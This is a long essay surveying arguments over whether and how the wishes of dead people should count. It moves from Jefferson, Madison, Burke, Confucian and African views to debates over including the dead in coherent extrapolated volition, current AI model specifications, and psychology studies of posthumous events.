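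He tests "always" on a case in which Tom is deciding whether to sell the house he inherited from his parents. Tom is indifferent. His sister used to oppose selling strongly but now mildly favours it. If we score her old preference at 8 and her new one at 3, treating them on a par means Tom should keep the house, against the wishes of the only living person who cares. In a more extreme case, we must choose between a world of people whose wishes for pleasure come true and a world where everyone has died but everything they wanted has happened. If the dead wanted those things strongly enough, "always" would require us to choose the empty world.

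The compromise is to give past preferences less weight, or to count them only when they don't compete with present ones. Rønnow-Rasmussen objects that nobody has explained why a preference should lose value by being past. He also argues that if satisfying a preference is valuable in itself, that value can't disappear because someone else wants something different. This is a problem for utilitarians, but a family or a legislature could use the second version as a tie-breaker. If Tom's sister had died still opposing the sale, he could keep the house for her sake without overriding anyone. The family or legislature would then need a reason for putting the living first other than the value of satisfied preferences.

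Krister Bykvist has argued that preference utilitarians can avoid the problem without excluding preferences merely because they are past. If he is right, we can disregard the roller-coaster wish without having to disregard the wishes of the dead.

### Wishes about oneself and wishes about other people

Many past preferences seem objectionable for reasons unrelated to their age. The grandmother who left a diary may have wanted her family to keep it private and her grandchildren to marry within her church. We can respect the first wish by leaving her papers alone, but the second is about how other people should live, and many of us would give it little or no weight even if she were still alive.

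Ronald Dworkin gave an argument for discounting such wishes. He distinguished personal preferences, which concern what someone will enjoy or have for himself, from external preferences, which concern what other people should get. If a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, Dworkin thought, counting the preferences of people who will never swim but admire athletes counts the swimmers' interests twice. The result is worse when the external preference is that a despised group should have less. H. L. A. Hart replied that counting an admirer's preference only counts that admirer once. Rønnow-Rasmussen judges that the arguments for excluding external preferences have not succeeded, though he uses the term more broadly, for any preference about something other than one's own experiences.

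Under Dworkin's rule, death makes no difference to such wishes, because they shouldn't have counted even while the person was alive. Under Hart's, we need a reason to stop counting them at death. One possible reason is that a dead person who wanted stricter marriage laws, unlike a living one, won't have to live under them and can't be argued out of her view. This reason has much less force against a wish about one's own body or name.

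Projects don't fit neatly on either side, because people often need others to finish what they started. *What We Owe the Past*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a conservationist who leaves a trust fund for saving rainforests. Later generations, who care about cuteness instead of biodiversity, spend it on wiping out 99.99% of the world's species, and the essay asks how the conservationist would feel. The case is effective partly because most readers share her values. Few would feel sorry for a man who left money for exterminating wolves if his descendants spent it on protecting them. The dead conservationist has a complaint about the use of her money, but someone alive today could object to the extinctions with equal justification.

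### Jefferson's nineteen years

In a September 1789 letter, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He took it as self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning they may use it but must not ruin it for those who come next. He wrote that the dead have "neither powers nor rights over it". He argued that an heir receives land because the living have made a law of inheritance, and that a generation relates to its predecessors as one independent nation does to another.

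Jefferson then calculated how long a law could last. A society binds itself by majority, so he reasoned that its decisions lose their authority once most of the adults alive when they were made have died. He used a table of 23,994 deaths compiled by the naturalist Buffon. If that many people were born each year and died at the ages in the table, the society would always have 617,703 members, of whom 348,417 would be over 21. Half of those adults would die within 18 years and 8 months. Jefferson rounded this to 19 years and concluded that every constitution, law and public debt naturally expires after that time.

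Jefferson considered the objection that the living can repeal any law they dislike. He replied that repeal is much harder than letting a law lapse, because factions, bribery and unequal representation get in the way. This is the most useful part of his argument for anyone deciding what values to build into a lasting institution or machine. The people who choose those values will die too, and if the values are hard to change, the dead will have a say in later decisions even if nobody intended it.

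In an 1824 letter to John Cartwright, Jefferson added that the dead "are not even things", because the matter that made up their bodies is now part of other animals, plants and minerals. This goes further than his political argument needs, because someone could think Zed has a claim to a cremation and still deny that Zed's generation may tax ours.

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison answered in February 1790 that nature gives the living the earth only in its natural state. The dead improved it, and their improvements "form a charge" on those who benefit, which the living can satisfy only by carrying out the wishes that came with them. For example, a generation that borrows to repel an invasion saves its descendants from conquest and may fairly leave them part of the debt. Madison added the condition that the living should not owe more than they received. He also feared that laws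 with an expiry date would make property insecure and encourage factions, and he preferred to assume that people consent to old laws unless they object.

Madison's argument gives some of the dead a claim, but it favours those who could attach conditions to what they left behind. Enslaved people improved a great deal of American land, including Madison's own plantation, and had no legal way to attach wishes to their work. If contribution creates the debt, they have as strong a claim as anyone.

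### Burke's partnership and Chesterton's democracy

In 1790 Edmund Burke described society as a partnership among the living, the dead and those not yet born. Thomas Paine replied the next year by asking what obligation could exist between two "nonentities", one dead and the other not yet born. Dees (2023), in *A Partnership for the Ages*, defends a modest version of Burke's idea. He concedes that this would be a strange contract. The partners never agreed to it, and nobody can enforce it, because whoever breaks it is never alive at the same time as the injured party. Anyone appointed to speak for the absent partners would be alive now and so have a conflict of interest.

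Dees compares the partnership to a marriage, in which the partners want particular things from each other but also want the marriage to continue. The partnership's main rule is reciprocity, which means that no generation should impose an obligation it would refuse to accept itself. He treats this as a matter of moral consistency, so the rule applies even if later people can do nothing for earlier ones. Each generation wants its successors to carry on its projects and traditions, so it has some reason to take its predecessors' projects seriously.

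The resulting duty is weak. Dees thinks we should follow a morally sound tradition if other things are equal, and abandon one only after carefully considering what we would lose. We needn't continue a failed project out of nostalgia, and we have no duty at all to continue an evil one. One of Dees's ancestors was a wheelwright in a Confederate cavalry regiment, and Dees sees no reason to carry on any tradition inherited from that ancestor. He also limits the partnership to a single society, and says modern Italy is only casually related to ancient Rome. The developer of an AI model with users in every country would therefore need a further argument to decide which dead people to consider.

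Janna Thompson argues in *Obligations of Justice and the Interests of the Dead* (2016) that respecting past generations includes giving weight to their objectives in policies that span generations, which makes them participants in setting those policies. If one generation began a national park for the sake of all later ones, their purpose would be a reason to keep it, apart from any pleasure we take in it now.

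G. K. Chesterton went further in *Orthodoxy* (1908), where he called tradition "the democracy of the dead". Democrats object to disqualifying people for the accident of their birth, he wrote, and tradition extends that objection to the accident of their death. He presented this as trust in ordinary people. If we respect a belief that most of our neighbours share, he argued, we should also respect one that most of our ancestors shared, rather than prefer a lone historian's opinion.

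That is a reason to consult the dead because they may be right, and it would hold even if they had no interests. It is weakest where we know something they didn't. For example, a thousand years of agreement about the causes of plague is very weak evidence of what causes it. A tradition is also a poor record of a vote. Many of Chesterton's ancestors may have quietly disagreed with it, but most people who lived under it left no trace of what they thought, and each generation passed on only the parts it wanted to keep.

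In *La democratie post mortem* (2003), Tim Mulgan proposed a way for the dead to cast actual votes. Every adult would get ten votes to use over a lifetime, with no obligation to vote in any particular election. People could leave unused votes to a proxy, with binding instructions that might even include how to consult them after death. With an election every four years, sixty years of adulthood would include about fifteen elections, so even people with no interest in posthumous voting would have to choose which elections mattered most.

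Mulgan defends the scheme on grounds of liberal neutrality, the principle that the state should not take sides between controversial religious and metaphysical beliefs. People disagree about what happens after death, and limiting the vote to the living presupposes that the dead have no legitimate interest in current politics. The fixed stock of votes lets each citizen act on her own view. A sceptic can use all ten votes while she is alive, and a believer who saves some gives up some influence during her life.

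A liberal could reply that we have a neutral reason to exclude the dead, since only the living have to obey the laws. But democracies let dying people vote on laws they will never live under, and many let citizens vote from abroad. A more practical limit of the scheme is that it would give nothing to people who have already died, because none of them saved any votes.

### Honouring the dead for the sake of the living

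In *Social Contract*, Partridge uses Alfred Nobel's will to illustrate how disregarding the wishes of the dead weakens a practice that the living rely on. Suppose Nobel's family had overturned the will and spent the money on hospitals and orphanages. They would then have had less assurance that anyone would respect their own wills. If this became common, people would stop making long-term gifts and lose the satisfaction of providing for things they cared about. If people had already been so cynical in Nobel's day, he might never have established the prize. Partridge calls the prize a dividend that society receives for keeping faith with the dead.

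This gives people a reason to carry out wills, but it doesn't show how far the practice should extend. Under any such arrangement, we accept some control from our predecessors in exchange for some control over our successors. As more people die, there are more wishes to honor, while each of us still has only one set of our own to protect. People who understood this would probably want a practice that covered their bodies, their promises and some of their property, perhaps for a limited time. They would have less reason to want one that made them live by the moral opinions of every earlier generation so that later generations would have to live by theirs.

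The contractual argument is also weak for people whom society never allowed to make plans. Nobody today fears that her own will might be ignored because of how we treat the wishes of people enslaved two centuries ago. Michael Ridge has argued that a society can owe reparations to the dead victims of slavery themselves, and can make them by doing what the victims would have wanted, such as helping their descendants. In *Duties to the Dead*, Stemplowska also argues that the living can mitigate some of the injustice that people suffered while alive, and so sometimes have a duty to do it. She rejects Max Horkheimer's view that past injuries are over and that "the slain are truly slain".

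If Ridge and Stemplowska are right, wrongs done to the dead can give their wishes weight that other people's wishes lack. An enslaved woman's hope that her grandchildren would own land would count for more than most old preferences because it would show how to make amends to her. But both arguments require that we can still do something for a person who has died, which is also at issue in the dispute about posthumous harm.

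### Ancestors as members of the community

Most people who make these arguments start with the living and ask whether to include the dead. Confucian writers began with the family, in which a son has duties to his parents that continue in a different form after their funeral. In the *Analects*, Confucius says that we should follow ritual in serving our parents while they live, burying them when they die, and sacrificing to them afterward. He also says that a son who keeps to his father's ways for three years after his father's death deserves to be called filial. The *Doctrine of the Mean* praises King Wu and the Duke of Zhou for carrying on their forefathers' purposes and completing their work.

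These duties don't rest on a theory of what the dead experience. When a disciple asked about serving spirits, Confucius asked in reply how someone who could not yet serve people could serve spirits. Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BCE, wrote that ordinary people regard sacrifice as serving ghosts, while the gentleman regards it as part of the human way. Through the rites, people express grief and gratitude and learn the reverence that the rest of social life depends on. The *Classic of Filial Piety* also says that a son must object when his father is about to do wrong, so filial duty isn't blind obedience. A good heir therefore has to understand what his ancestors were trying to do and judge how to continue it well, which is different from adding their preferences to a total.

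African traditions vary greatly, but in many of them the dead are still members of the family with a role in its affairs. The Kenyan philosopher John Mbiti used the term "living-dead" for the dead whom someone still remembers by name. Their families speak to them, offer them food and drink, and expect them to take an interest in what happens at home. After the last person who knew them dies, they gradually lose their personal ties to the family. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu emphasized that the Akan respect their ancestors much as they respect living elders, and argued that it is a mistake to call this worship. The anthropologist Igor Kopytoff reported that the Suku of what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo addressed their dead elders in much the same way as their living ones.

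The living owe the ancestors remembrance and good conduct, and the ancestors are expected to protect the family and punish those who damage it. In many communities, the dead become ancestors only if they lived upright lives and, often, only if they also reached old age and had children. People also seek the ancestors' opinions through dreams and divination, so someone within the tradition need not share Partridge's assumption that the dead have nothing more to say.

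The contrast with Jefferson is clearest on land. A Nigerian chief is widely quoted as telling a British colonial committee in 1912 that land belongs to a vast family of which many members are dead, few are living and countless are still unborn. Burke would have recognized the idea, but the chief was describing who owned the land, so a living head of the family who sold it for his own benefit would be selling something that wasn't his. Mulgan's neutrality argument is strongest here, because a decision procedure that includes only living people rules out this account of who belongs to the community before anyone can defend it.

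### Living every life once

William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) opens by asking the reader to imagine living every human life, one after another, in order of birth. Living the lives of everyone so far would take almost four trillion years, and then you would live all the future lives. You would be both the slaveholder and the enslaved person, and you would care a great deal about how things go for people in the far future, because you would be those people. The philosopher C. I. Lewis had proposed a similar way of comparing lives in the 1940s.

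MacAskill used the thought experiment to argue for concern about the future, but it includes every past life on equal terms. Whether that gives us any reason to act depends on what makes each life go well. Suppose that the value of the whole sequence is the sum of the values of the lives in it:

U = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

When we compare two things we could do today, only the terms our choice can change matter. If each u measures experience, the terms for dead people are the same whatever we do, so they cancel out. A commenter on *What We Owe the Past* raises this objection to the idea of increasing past people's utility, since their experiences have already happened. If each u also measures whether the person's desires come true, our actions can still change some of those terms. Burying Zed, for example, lowers U by as much as it lowers the value of his life. The thought experiment therefore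 can't settle whether the dead have claims on us, because we have to answer that question before we can calculate the sum.

The answer also depends on when in the sequence we ask. Someone about to begin the first life, and as impatient as most people, would care more about the early lives than the later ones. Someone who has reached the present has already lived all those lives. As Zed she wanted to be cremated, but she has since lived as many other people and no longer wants it. She is in the same position as Brandt's son on his fiftieth birthday, and we can't say whether she should honour Zed's wish until we know whether he should ride the roller-coaster.

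Her position does give her one reason that the boy's case lacks. She still has billions of lives to live, and in many of them she will lie dying and hope that the people around her keep their word.

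## Written proposals: whom designers of AI values include

Anyone who designs an AI to act on people's wishes has to decide whose wishes count, with or without a theory of what we owe the dead. Designers have argued about that choice most openly in discussions of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's plan for a superintelligence powerful enough to shape the whole future. Nobody yet knows how to implement CEV, but its supporters and critics have given reasons for including or excluding the dead, and many of those reasons also apply to less ambitious systems.

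### How CEV works

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) begins with a man called Fred who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box A does what he asked but doesn't give him what he wanted. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. Extrapolating Fred's volition means working out what he would choose under better conditions than his actual ones.

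The procedure starts from the wishes of a set of people, called the extrapolation base. The AI models each person's mind, using a complete readout of the brain if it can get one and cruder evidence if it can't. It then estimates what each person would want if they knew more (as Fred would if he could see into the boxes) and had thought longer and more intelligently.

The AI also estimates what people would want if they were more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve. He says he wants to protect others, but his real reason is that he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition because the man Fred hopes to become would be horrified by it. Finally, the AI has to model how people would change one another by living and arguing together, since nobody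 develops their values alone.

The AI then looks for agreement, weighing how strong and clear a wish is as well as how many people hold it. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people can cancel a weak and confused one held by 60%. A wish counts for less if it has a lot of "muddle", Yudkowsky's word for self-contradiction, or "spread", which means that the AI can't predict what the person would end up wanting. He also defines "distance" as how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about, and distance should weaken a "do this" faster than a "don't". Where the AI finds no clear answer, it should not guess.

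Whatever people turn out to agree on can replace CEV itself. Yudkowsky calls CEV an "initial dynamic", whose main purpose is to find out what humanity would want to run instead, which might be a different AI, a constitution or nothing at all. While writing the essay, he decided that even his rules about agreement should probably be left to whatever replaces CEV, because a system that needs near-unanimity to change its own rules would be stuck with the programmers' first choices.

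### Extrapolating someone who has died

The 2004 essay bases CEV on the people alive at the time, whom Yudkowsky puts at six billion. He gives no argument there for leaving out the dead. A reader, Christian Rovner, asked whether the idea was to treat "current and historical humans" as a data set and project its trends forward. Yudkowsky answered that he was thinking of a detailed model of each individual mind. His answer addressed the question about trends but not the mention of historical humans.

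None of the four changes requires a person to be alive. Fred, in Yudkowsky's example, is a hunter-gatherer from islands where nobody has heard of artificial intelligence, and he would need years of education before he could say what an AI should do. Yudkowsky thinks Fred's wishes matter anyway. Fred doesn't know what a paperclip is, but he would not want a machine to fill the solar system with them. A peasant who died in 1300 is in much the same position, so ignorance of the modern world can't be what disqualifies him.

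An AI would have much less evidence about the peasant than about Fred. It could examine Fred's brain, while the peasant may have left only some bones and a line in a manor's accounts. Thousands of men who wanted different things would fit that evidence, so his volition would have a lot of spread and his individual vote would count for little. A diary would reduce the spread, so if designers added all the dead to the base on equal terms, people who wrote a lot, or whom others wrote about, would have more influence than everyone else. This inequality might matter less for wishes that nearly everyone in a period shared, because Yudkowsky expects some wishes of a whole population to be easier to predict than those of any one member.

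The dead also lack the living's ability to object when others extrapolate their wishes. Yudkowsky warns people against extrapolating each other in everyday life, because we are bad at it and too fond of interfering for others' own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky thinks we should accept his answer. The grandmother who left the diary can never object in this way. Yudkowsky thinks that different precautions apply to a superintelligence, but he also expects CEV to give way to direct voting once people are wise enough for it. The living would then vote for themselves instead of being represented by models, while the dead would still have to be modeled.

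### Should the past have a veto?

In a passage of the essay that sounds as if it is about the dead, Yudkowsky asks, "should the past have a veto over the future?", and imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but he thinks most would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was worth it if it led there. Other white Americans would have been appalled that federal law no longer let each state's white voters decide whether black people were people. He adds that *The Matrix* and the dancers on MTV would also have been hard to take.

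In context, though, the veto belongs to the programmers. Yudkowsky is discussing whether they should review the AI's planned outcome before letting it proceed, or appoint a "Last Judge" to review it and answer only yes or no. The people of 1800 stand for us in this comparison. Something about the distant future will horrify us even if it is a great improvement, so our horror would be poor evidence that the AI had made a mistake.

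The passage counts against giving anyone a veto based on their first reaction, but CEV doesn't use first reactions. A slaveholder of 1800 would enter the base as the man he would have become if he had known more, thought longer and grown up further in other people's company. Perhaps that man would still have defended slavery. Yudkowsky accepts the same risk with the living. He admits that 80% of humanity might turn out selfish even after extrapolation, and might vote to disenfranchise the rest, but refuses to exclude them in advance. He also dislikes giving wise and kind people more weight, which he says "smacks of disenfranchisement". A designer who agrees with him can't exclude the dead for having had bad values.

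Under Yudkowsky's original rules, the AI would need less agreement to block a change than to make one, so a version of the worry about a veto remains. The extrapolated wishes of people who died long ago would often be far from what they actually thought, and that distance would weaken their wishes to make changes faster than their wishes to block them. A large group of dead people would therefore affect the future mainly by preventing changes.

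### Bostrom's question

Ten years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom explicitly asked about the dead in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He treats the extrapolation base as a setting that CEV leaves open, and points out that "everybody" doesn't specify who belongs in it. He asks about embryos, patients with severe dementia, and whether each hemisphere of a split-brain patient gets its own weight. He then asks about people who have died, followed by future people, animals, digital minds and extraterrestrials.

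Bostrom suggests that the AI could start with the adults alive when it is created and use their extrapolated wishes to determine whether and how to include others. This would avoid having to answer all of these questions in advance. He thinks the exact boundary may not matter much for groups such as fetuses, because there are relatively few of them. That reasoning doesn't apply to the dead, who greatly outnumber the living.

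Someone outside the base can still benefit from the wishes of people inside it. If the diarist's grandson and his aunt would both, on reflection, want the family to respect her note, the AI has a reason to respect it. But Bostrom warns that if a system acts only on broad agreement, an ungenerous minority inside the base could block protection for everyone outside it. He has animals and digital minds in mind, but the dead would face the same problem. Suppose most living people would want an AI to honour instructions about bodies and private papers, but a determined minority objected to spending anything on people who can't benefit. The AI might then do nothing, although including the dead in the base would have changed the result.

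The case for adding animals directly is stronger than the case for adding the dead in one respect. If extrapolated humans did not care about animals, a powerful AI might allow animal suffering on an enormous scale. Nobody can cause the dead to suffer, so leaving them out by mistake would be a smaller disaster, and on a hedonist view of well-being it would not harm them.

Bostrom also discusses a proposal that needs no extrapolation base. Designers could tell the AI to do whatever is morally right and rely on its superior intelligence to work out what that is. If publishing the diary would wrong the woman who wrote it, the AI would refuse, even if no living person had agreed to give her standing. But "morally right" is hard to define, and the right action might be one that no living person wants. In a compromise version, the AI takes the morally permissible action that humanity's CEV would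 prefer. Duties to the dead, if there are any, would then limit what the living could choose.

### Why start with the living?

Yudkowsky's fuller answer is in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on a website of explanatory articles. It defends a base of existing humans against several wider alternatives, starting with mammals, and gives three reasons for leaving mammals out:

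1. Including them might be a mistake, and the programmers would have fixed it in place. If it is right to include them, extrapolated humans will decide to do so.
2. We could care about the welfare of animals and still regret giving power to their extrapolated wishes, which might be very strange.
3. People disagree about animals, and the programmers have no special reason to side with those who want them included. People who care about animals can spend some of their own influence on protecting them.

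As the entry acknowledges, the first two reasons alone would justify too much. The programmers could use them to exclude every living person except themselves, since including the rest of us might also be a mistake and our wishes might also turn out to be terrible. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third reason, which concerns the parties to an agreement. Living people, unlike animals, can support the project, put up with it, or get angry at a small group that seems to be taking over the world.

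Arbital concedes that the dead have contributed, and gives the example of I. J. Good, a British mathematician who wrote in the 1960s about machines that would design better machines. It also concedes that the wishes of the dead are less likely to be alien to us than those of animals or extraterrestrials. It argues for excluding the dead because "the people who are still alive" is a simple boundary that includes everyone in the current political process. This boundary is meant to be a Schelling point, an option that people settle on without negotiating because it stands out. If it would be fair to include Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction and died in 1964, Arbital says a supermajority of the extrapolated living can add him, and that he won't be able to object if they don't.

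The 2004 essay offers a better argument for starting with the living. Yudkowsky considers an AI that would give each individual their own wish instead of looking for agreement across humanity. He rejects this as a starting point because a collective procedure could later turn itself into an individual one, but not the reverse. A first step should leave the other options open. If the base starts with the living, they can admit the dead later, but if it starts with everyone who has ever lived, the living are a small minority and may be unable to remove the dead without the dead's consent.

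That would justify starting with the living even if the dead have a strong claim, but it wouldn't justify requiring a supermajority to include the dead. In 2004 Yudkowsky was content to let a majority decide whether chimpanzees should become citizens. If excluding the dead is a mistake, a higher threshold would make it harder to correct.

### Children, uncontacted tribes and frozen patients

The remark about Szilard suggests that people count because they could object. But Arbital also includes living people who can't object, namely very young children, tribes that have never heard of AI and "retrievable cryonics patients". It gives four reasons: ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring powerless dead people, the living will be present in the future that the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence, and including them keeps the boundary simple.

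Cryonics patients are people whose bodies or brains a company has stored at very low temperatures in the hope that future technology will revive them. Doctors have declared them dead. The boundary therefore roughly separates people who will be around to experience the result from people who won't, rather than the legally living from the legally dead. This is easier to defend, because people who have to live in a future have an obvious stake in it, but it is also less simple, because the programmers would have to know, or let the AI decide, which patients can be revived.

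The other reasons separate the two groups less well. A widow whose husband was cremated last year may be just as offended by his exclusion as one whose husband's body was frozen. Many people have the intuition that it is worse to ignore the powerless living, but families who regard their ancestors as members with a say in the family's affairs may not share it, and so may not see "everyone alive" as a natural boundary.

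Arbital's proposed safeguard against a selfish majority adds another complication. After working out what everyone alive would want, the AI works out what the contributors to the project would want, weighted by how much each contributed. The contributors can only approve or reject the first result. The weighting doesn't depend on being alive, so a programmer who worked on the AI for ten years and died a week before its launch would have no share in the first stage but might have a large one in the second. The second stage is closer than the first to Madison's view that the improvements made by the dead gave them a claim on the living.

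### Rival boundaries

In a comment on the Arbital entry, one reader denies that equal weight for the living stands out from the alternatives. The reader imagines Alice defending that rule against four people who prefer others. Bob wants equal weight for every creature whose wishes an AI could extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, wants weight to follow people's current influence. Dennis, who is old-fashioned, wants equal weight for every human who has ever lived. Evelyn, who has many children, wants to count future generations. They can certainly argue over these rules, though perhaps none of them has a decisive moral argument.

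The commenter also questions whether Alice's rule would stop people fighting over the AI. On this view, the natural way to do that is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to defect. Equal weight would instead take a great deal of influence away from researchers, investors and regulators, who are best placed to cause trouble. The reply points to newly added sections of the entry, on selfish majorities and on why to include everyone, but says they probably won't satisfy the commenter. The published case for including only the living therefore seems to be partly a response to this objection.

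The objection weakens Alice's position but gives little support to Dennis's. A rule that gives people influence to stop them from defecting gives the dead none, because they can't defect. Such a rule can help Dennis only if enough living people share his view and would refuse to cooperate with an AI that disregarded their ancestors.

Dennis could make a stronger case with an argument that Yudkowsky uses for another purpose. To test whether his plan is fair, Yudkowsky asks what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were writing a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake, and what advice they would give him. They couldn't persuade him to extrapolate only the wishes of Muslims, so they would instead ask him to include the whole world. We can run the same test across time. If the programmers lived in 1300, we would want them to consider our wishes as well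 as those of their contemporaries, and if they could advise us, they would presumably ask us to consider theirs. If we should be impartial between periods as well as between living groups, we should include more than just everyone alive, which leads to something more like Dennis's proposal.

*CEV*, a utilitarian critique of the proposal, concludes that the choice of minds is "totally arbitrary". It asks why the base should exclude animals, dead humans, humans who might have been born but weren't, and machines whose only goal is to make paperclips. It argues that wherever designers draw the line, they have already put their own values into the process. This seems right, but it doesn't follow that every line is equally bad. Alice's boundary excludes both Leo Szilard and paperclip maximizers, and someone could have a good reason to admit only one of them.

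### Hubinger's two stages

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger objects more specifically that if CEV starts with everyone alive, people could manipulate who is included. Someone who expected an AI to run CEV would have a reason to prolong the lives of people whose values they liked and to let others die. Yudkowsky wanted a procedure that gave nobody a motive to fight over how it starts, and Hubinger thinks that including only the living falls short of that standard.

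His second complaint is that the boundary depends on luck. It excludes someone who dies the day before the AI starts but includes someone who dies the day after. Hubinger asks about people who have recently died, people about to be born, and people in other branches of history that exist on some interpretations of quantum mechanics. He worries about "tyrannies of the present", in which the people who happen to be alive impose unjust policies on those who aren't.

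Hubinger proposes running coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) twice. In the first run, the people available decide only what should count as a human for this purpose. The second run extrapolates everyone who meets that definition to work out what the AI should value. If the people in the first run decide that having lived at any time is enough, the dead would take part in the second as full members. Hubinger grants that ordinary CEV might produce the same arrangement, but he sees a benefit in fixing the order beforehand. He also thinks that this matters little for today's alignment problems, and that future AIs should probably settle such questions.

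One reply argues that it would be simpler to decide membership within the ordinary process. The AI could start with roughly everyone alive above some level of development at a chosen moment, then expand or shrink the group as its members' extrapolated wishes required. A special procedure fixed in advance might add to the danger, because a powerful faction that disliked it would have a reason to seize control before it ran. Another reply points out that people can already change who is alive through war and murder, and have reasons to do so unrelated to CEV. It suggests fixing membership at a particular date and time, and adds that everyone included has preferences about past and future people, which should be enough to prevent radical injustice.

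A timestamp would stop anyone from changing the membership after the chosen moment. It wouldn't stop them beforehand if they knew the date, and luck would still matter because someone will always have died just before the cutoff. Hubinger's first stage has the same weaknesses, because only living people vote in it. But they vote on a general question, how to define "human", and a selfish person would find it harder to exclude a particular rival through that definition than by outliving him.

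In a third reply, a commenter doubts that fixing this one choice would help much, because if the living were so thoughtless that they wouldn't consider the question of membership unless made to, they would get hundreds of other choices wrong as well. Another commenter accepts a tyranny of the present as long as it follows what present people would want after reflection. That commenter is more open to including the recently dead than to including people in other branches of history, but neither that commenter nor anyone else in the exchange has so far offered a theory of how much weight to give the recently dead.

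### Does the choice of base change the outcome?

Some supporters of CEV think the argument over membership matters less than it appears to. Arbital asks what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had built the first superintelligence. Following their stated values, they might have programmed it to bring about glorious deaths in battle. CEV is meant to be a procedure they could have used without ruining the future for us. If extrapolation corrected their errors that thoroughly, their extrapolated wishes and ours would produce roughly the same outcome, and adding the Greeks to the people whose wishes we extrapolate would change very little.

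Sceptics reply that people who start with different values may never converge, however much they learn. They suspect that most people in the West today would hate a future extrapolated from the values of Europeans in 1300. Yudkowsky left open in 2004 whether people's values would converge, and Arbital describes it as unlikely that all humans are implicitly asking the same moral questions. If the sceptics are right, it matters a great deal whose values are extrapolated, and leaving out the dead would exclude moral views that the living could not recover through reflection.

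Even if everyone agreed about morality, an AI would still need information about the dead. It might learn everything about ethics from living people, including that families should follow funeral instructions, and still be unable to infer that Zed wanted a cremation without evidence about Zed. The convergence argument therefore applies to the moral views of the dead but not to their wishes about their own bodies, papers and names, and those wishes have the best claim to be counted.

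### Specifications for today's models

The companies that train current models write narrower specifications, which mostly cover whose instructions a model follows and whose interests it considers while following them. OpenAI has its models follow a chain of command made up of the company, the developers who build products on its models, and the users, so the diarist is not included.

People outside a chain of command can still have interests that count, as third parties do in Anthropic's constitution. We can't tell what either company's document implies for the diary without knowing how its general terms apply after death. A rule about private information could protect a person only until death, for as long as close relatives live, or for ever. A rule that a model should not imitate real people without their consent has to specify who can consent for the dead, or it will forbid either every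 imitation of them or none. A company can revise its answers whenever it publishes a new version, so a mistake here would be much easier to correct than a mistake in the base of a CEV.

OpenAI says it wants more people to be able to "access, understand, and help shape" AI, which only the living can do. When a developer asks the public to propose principles or vote on them, the dead gain protection only if a participant suggests it and others agree. This resembles the arrangement in which the living decide whether to admit Szilard, except that nobody extrapolates the participants first, so they answer with their current beliefs about the dead.

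## Experiments and surveys: what people believe and want

Heathwood begins his chapter on posthumous harm with the impression that most people, when asked, say nothing can benefit or harm them once they are dead. He mentions a recent paper on compensation whose author takes it as obvious, without argument, that a killer can no longer compensate the victim. The chapter *Posthumous harms* starts from nearly the opposite impression, that many people think we harm the dead when we speak ill of them, misuse their bodies or break promises we made at their deathbeds. Both impressions could be right, since many people can still be a minority. People may also answer an abstract question differently from one that lists examples of bad behavior.

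Levenbook makes the related claim that people are generally more willing to accept that the dead can be wronged than that they can be harmed. *Contextual Exceptionalism After Death*, an article about research on dead patients' health data, assumes that most people consider it wrong to defame the dead or break a deathbed promise, whether or not harm is the reason. If Levenbook is right, the public might accept an AI system that avoids wronging the dead more readily than one that adds their interests to everyone else's. Psychologists have evidence bearing on both claims, though they collected most of it while studying something else.

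### Lives that change after death

Rozin and Stellar (2009), in *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*, asked 68 students at the University of Pennsylvania to read 18 short life stories. Two of the lives appeared twice, once ending at death and once with a later event added. Alex discovers a drug that cures a painful disease, and the world praises him until he dies at 75. In the longer version, people find out after his death that the drug causes serious birth defects, and his reputation collapses. Jose, a political activist, goes to prison as a traitor at 35 and dies there forty years later. In the longer version, his country comes to honour him as a hero after his death. The students rated each life from 0 to 100 and could not look back at their earlier answers.

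| Average rating | Story ends at death | Story includes later event |
|---|---|---|
| Alex: how good the life is | 86.0 | 57.9 |
| Alex: total happiness | 84.8 | 71.7 |
| Jose: how good the life is | 24.6 | 46.1 |
| Jose: total happiness | 30.0 | 38.8 |

The students rated Jerry, who works hard, raises two children and likes fly-fishing, at 68.1 for goodness, so the later event moved Alex's rating from well above Jerry's to well below it. Scarre thought it sounded strained to say that posthumous fame improved the life of his miserable painter, but the students gave Jose 21 more points for posthumous fame.

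This looks like evidence against Heathwood's impression, but there are other explanations. Alex's drug was presumably damaging babies while he was alive, and people found out after his death. The students may have marked him down for harm he had been doing all along. Jose's fame came later, but readers could also infer from it that he had been an important thinker. A cleaner test would keep the life the same and change only something afterwards, such as a funeral.

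The happiness ratings are another reason for caution. Nothing that happened after Alex died could change how happy he had felt, yet the students took 13 points off his total happiness. Rozin and Stellar suggest that a bad ending may affect every judgement about a life, or that readers struggle to set aside what they know and Alex didn't. Either process could also explain part of the larger fall in goodness. The students also didn't seem to apply a consistent view about posthumous events, since those who marked Alex down the most were no more likely than others to mark Jose up.

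The researchers ruled out one alternative explanation, that people prefer lives that make good stories. A second group of 38 students found the longer version of Jose's life the most engaging of the stories, though the first group had rated it the second-worst life. Religiosity made almost no difference to the results, but the researchers didn't ask whether participants believed in an afterlife.

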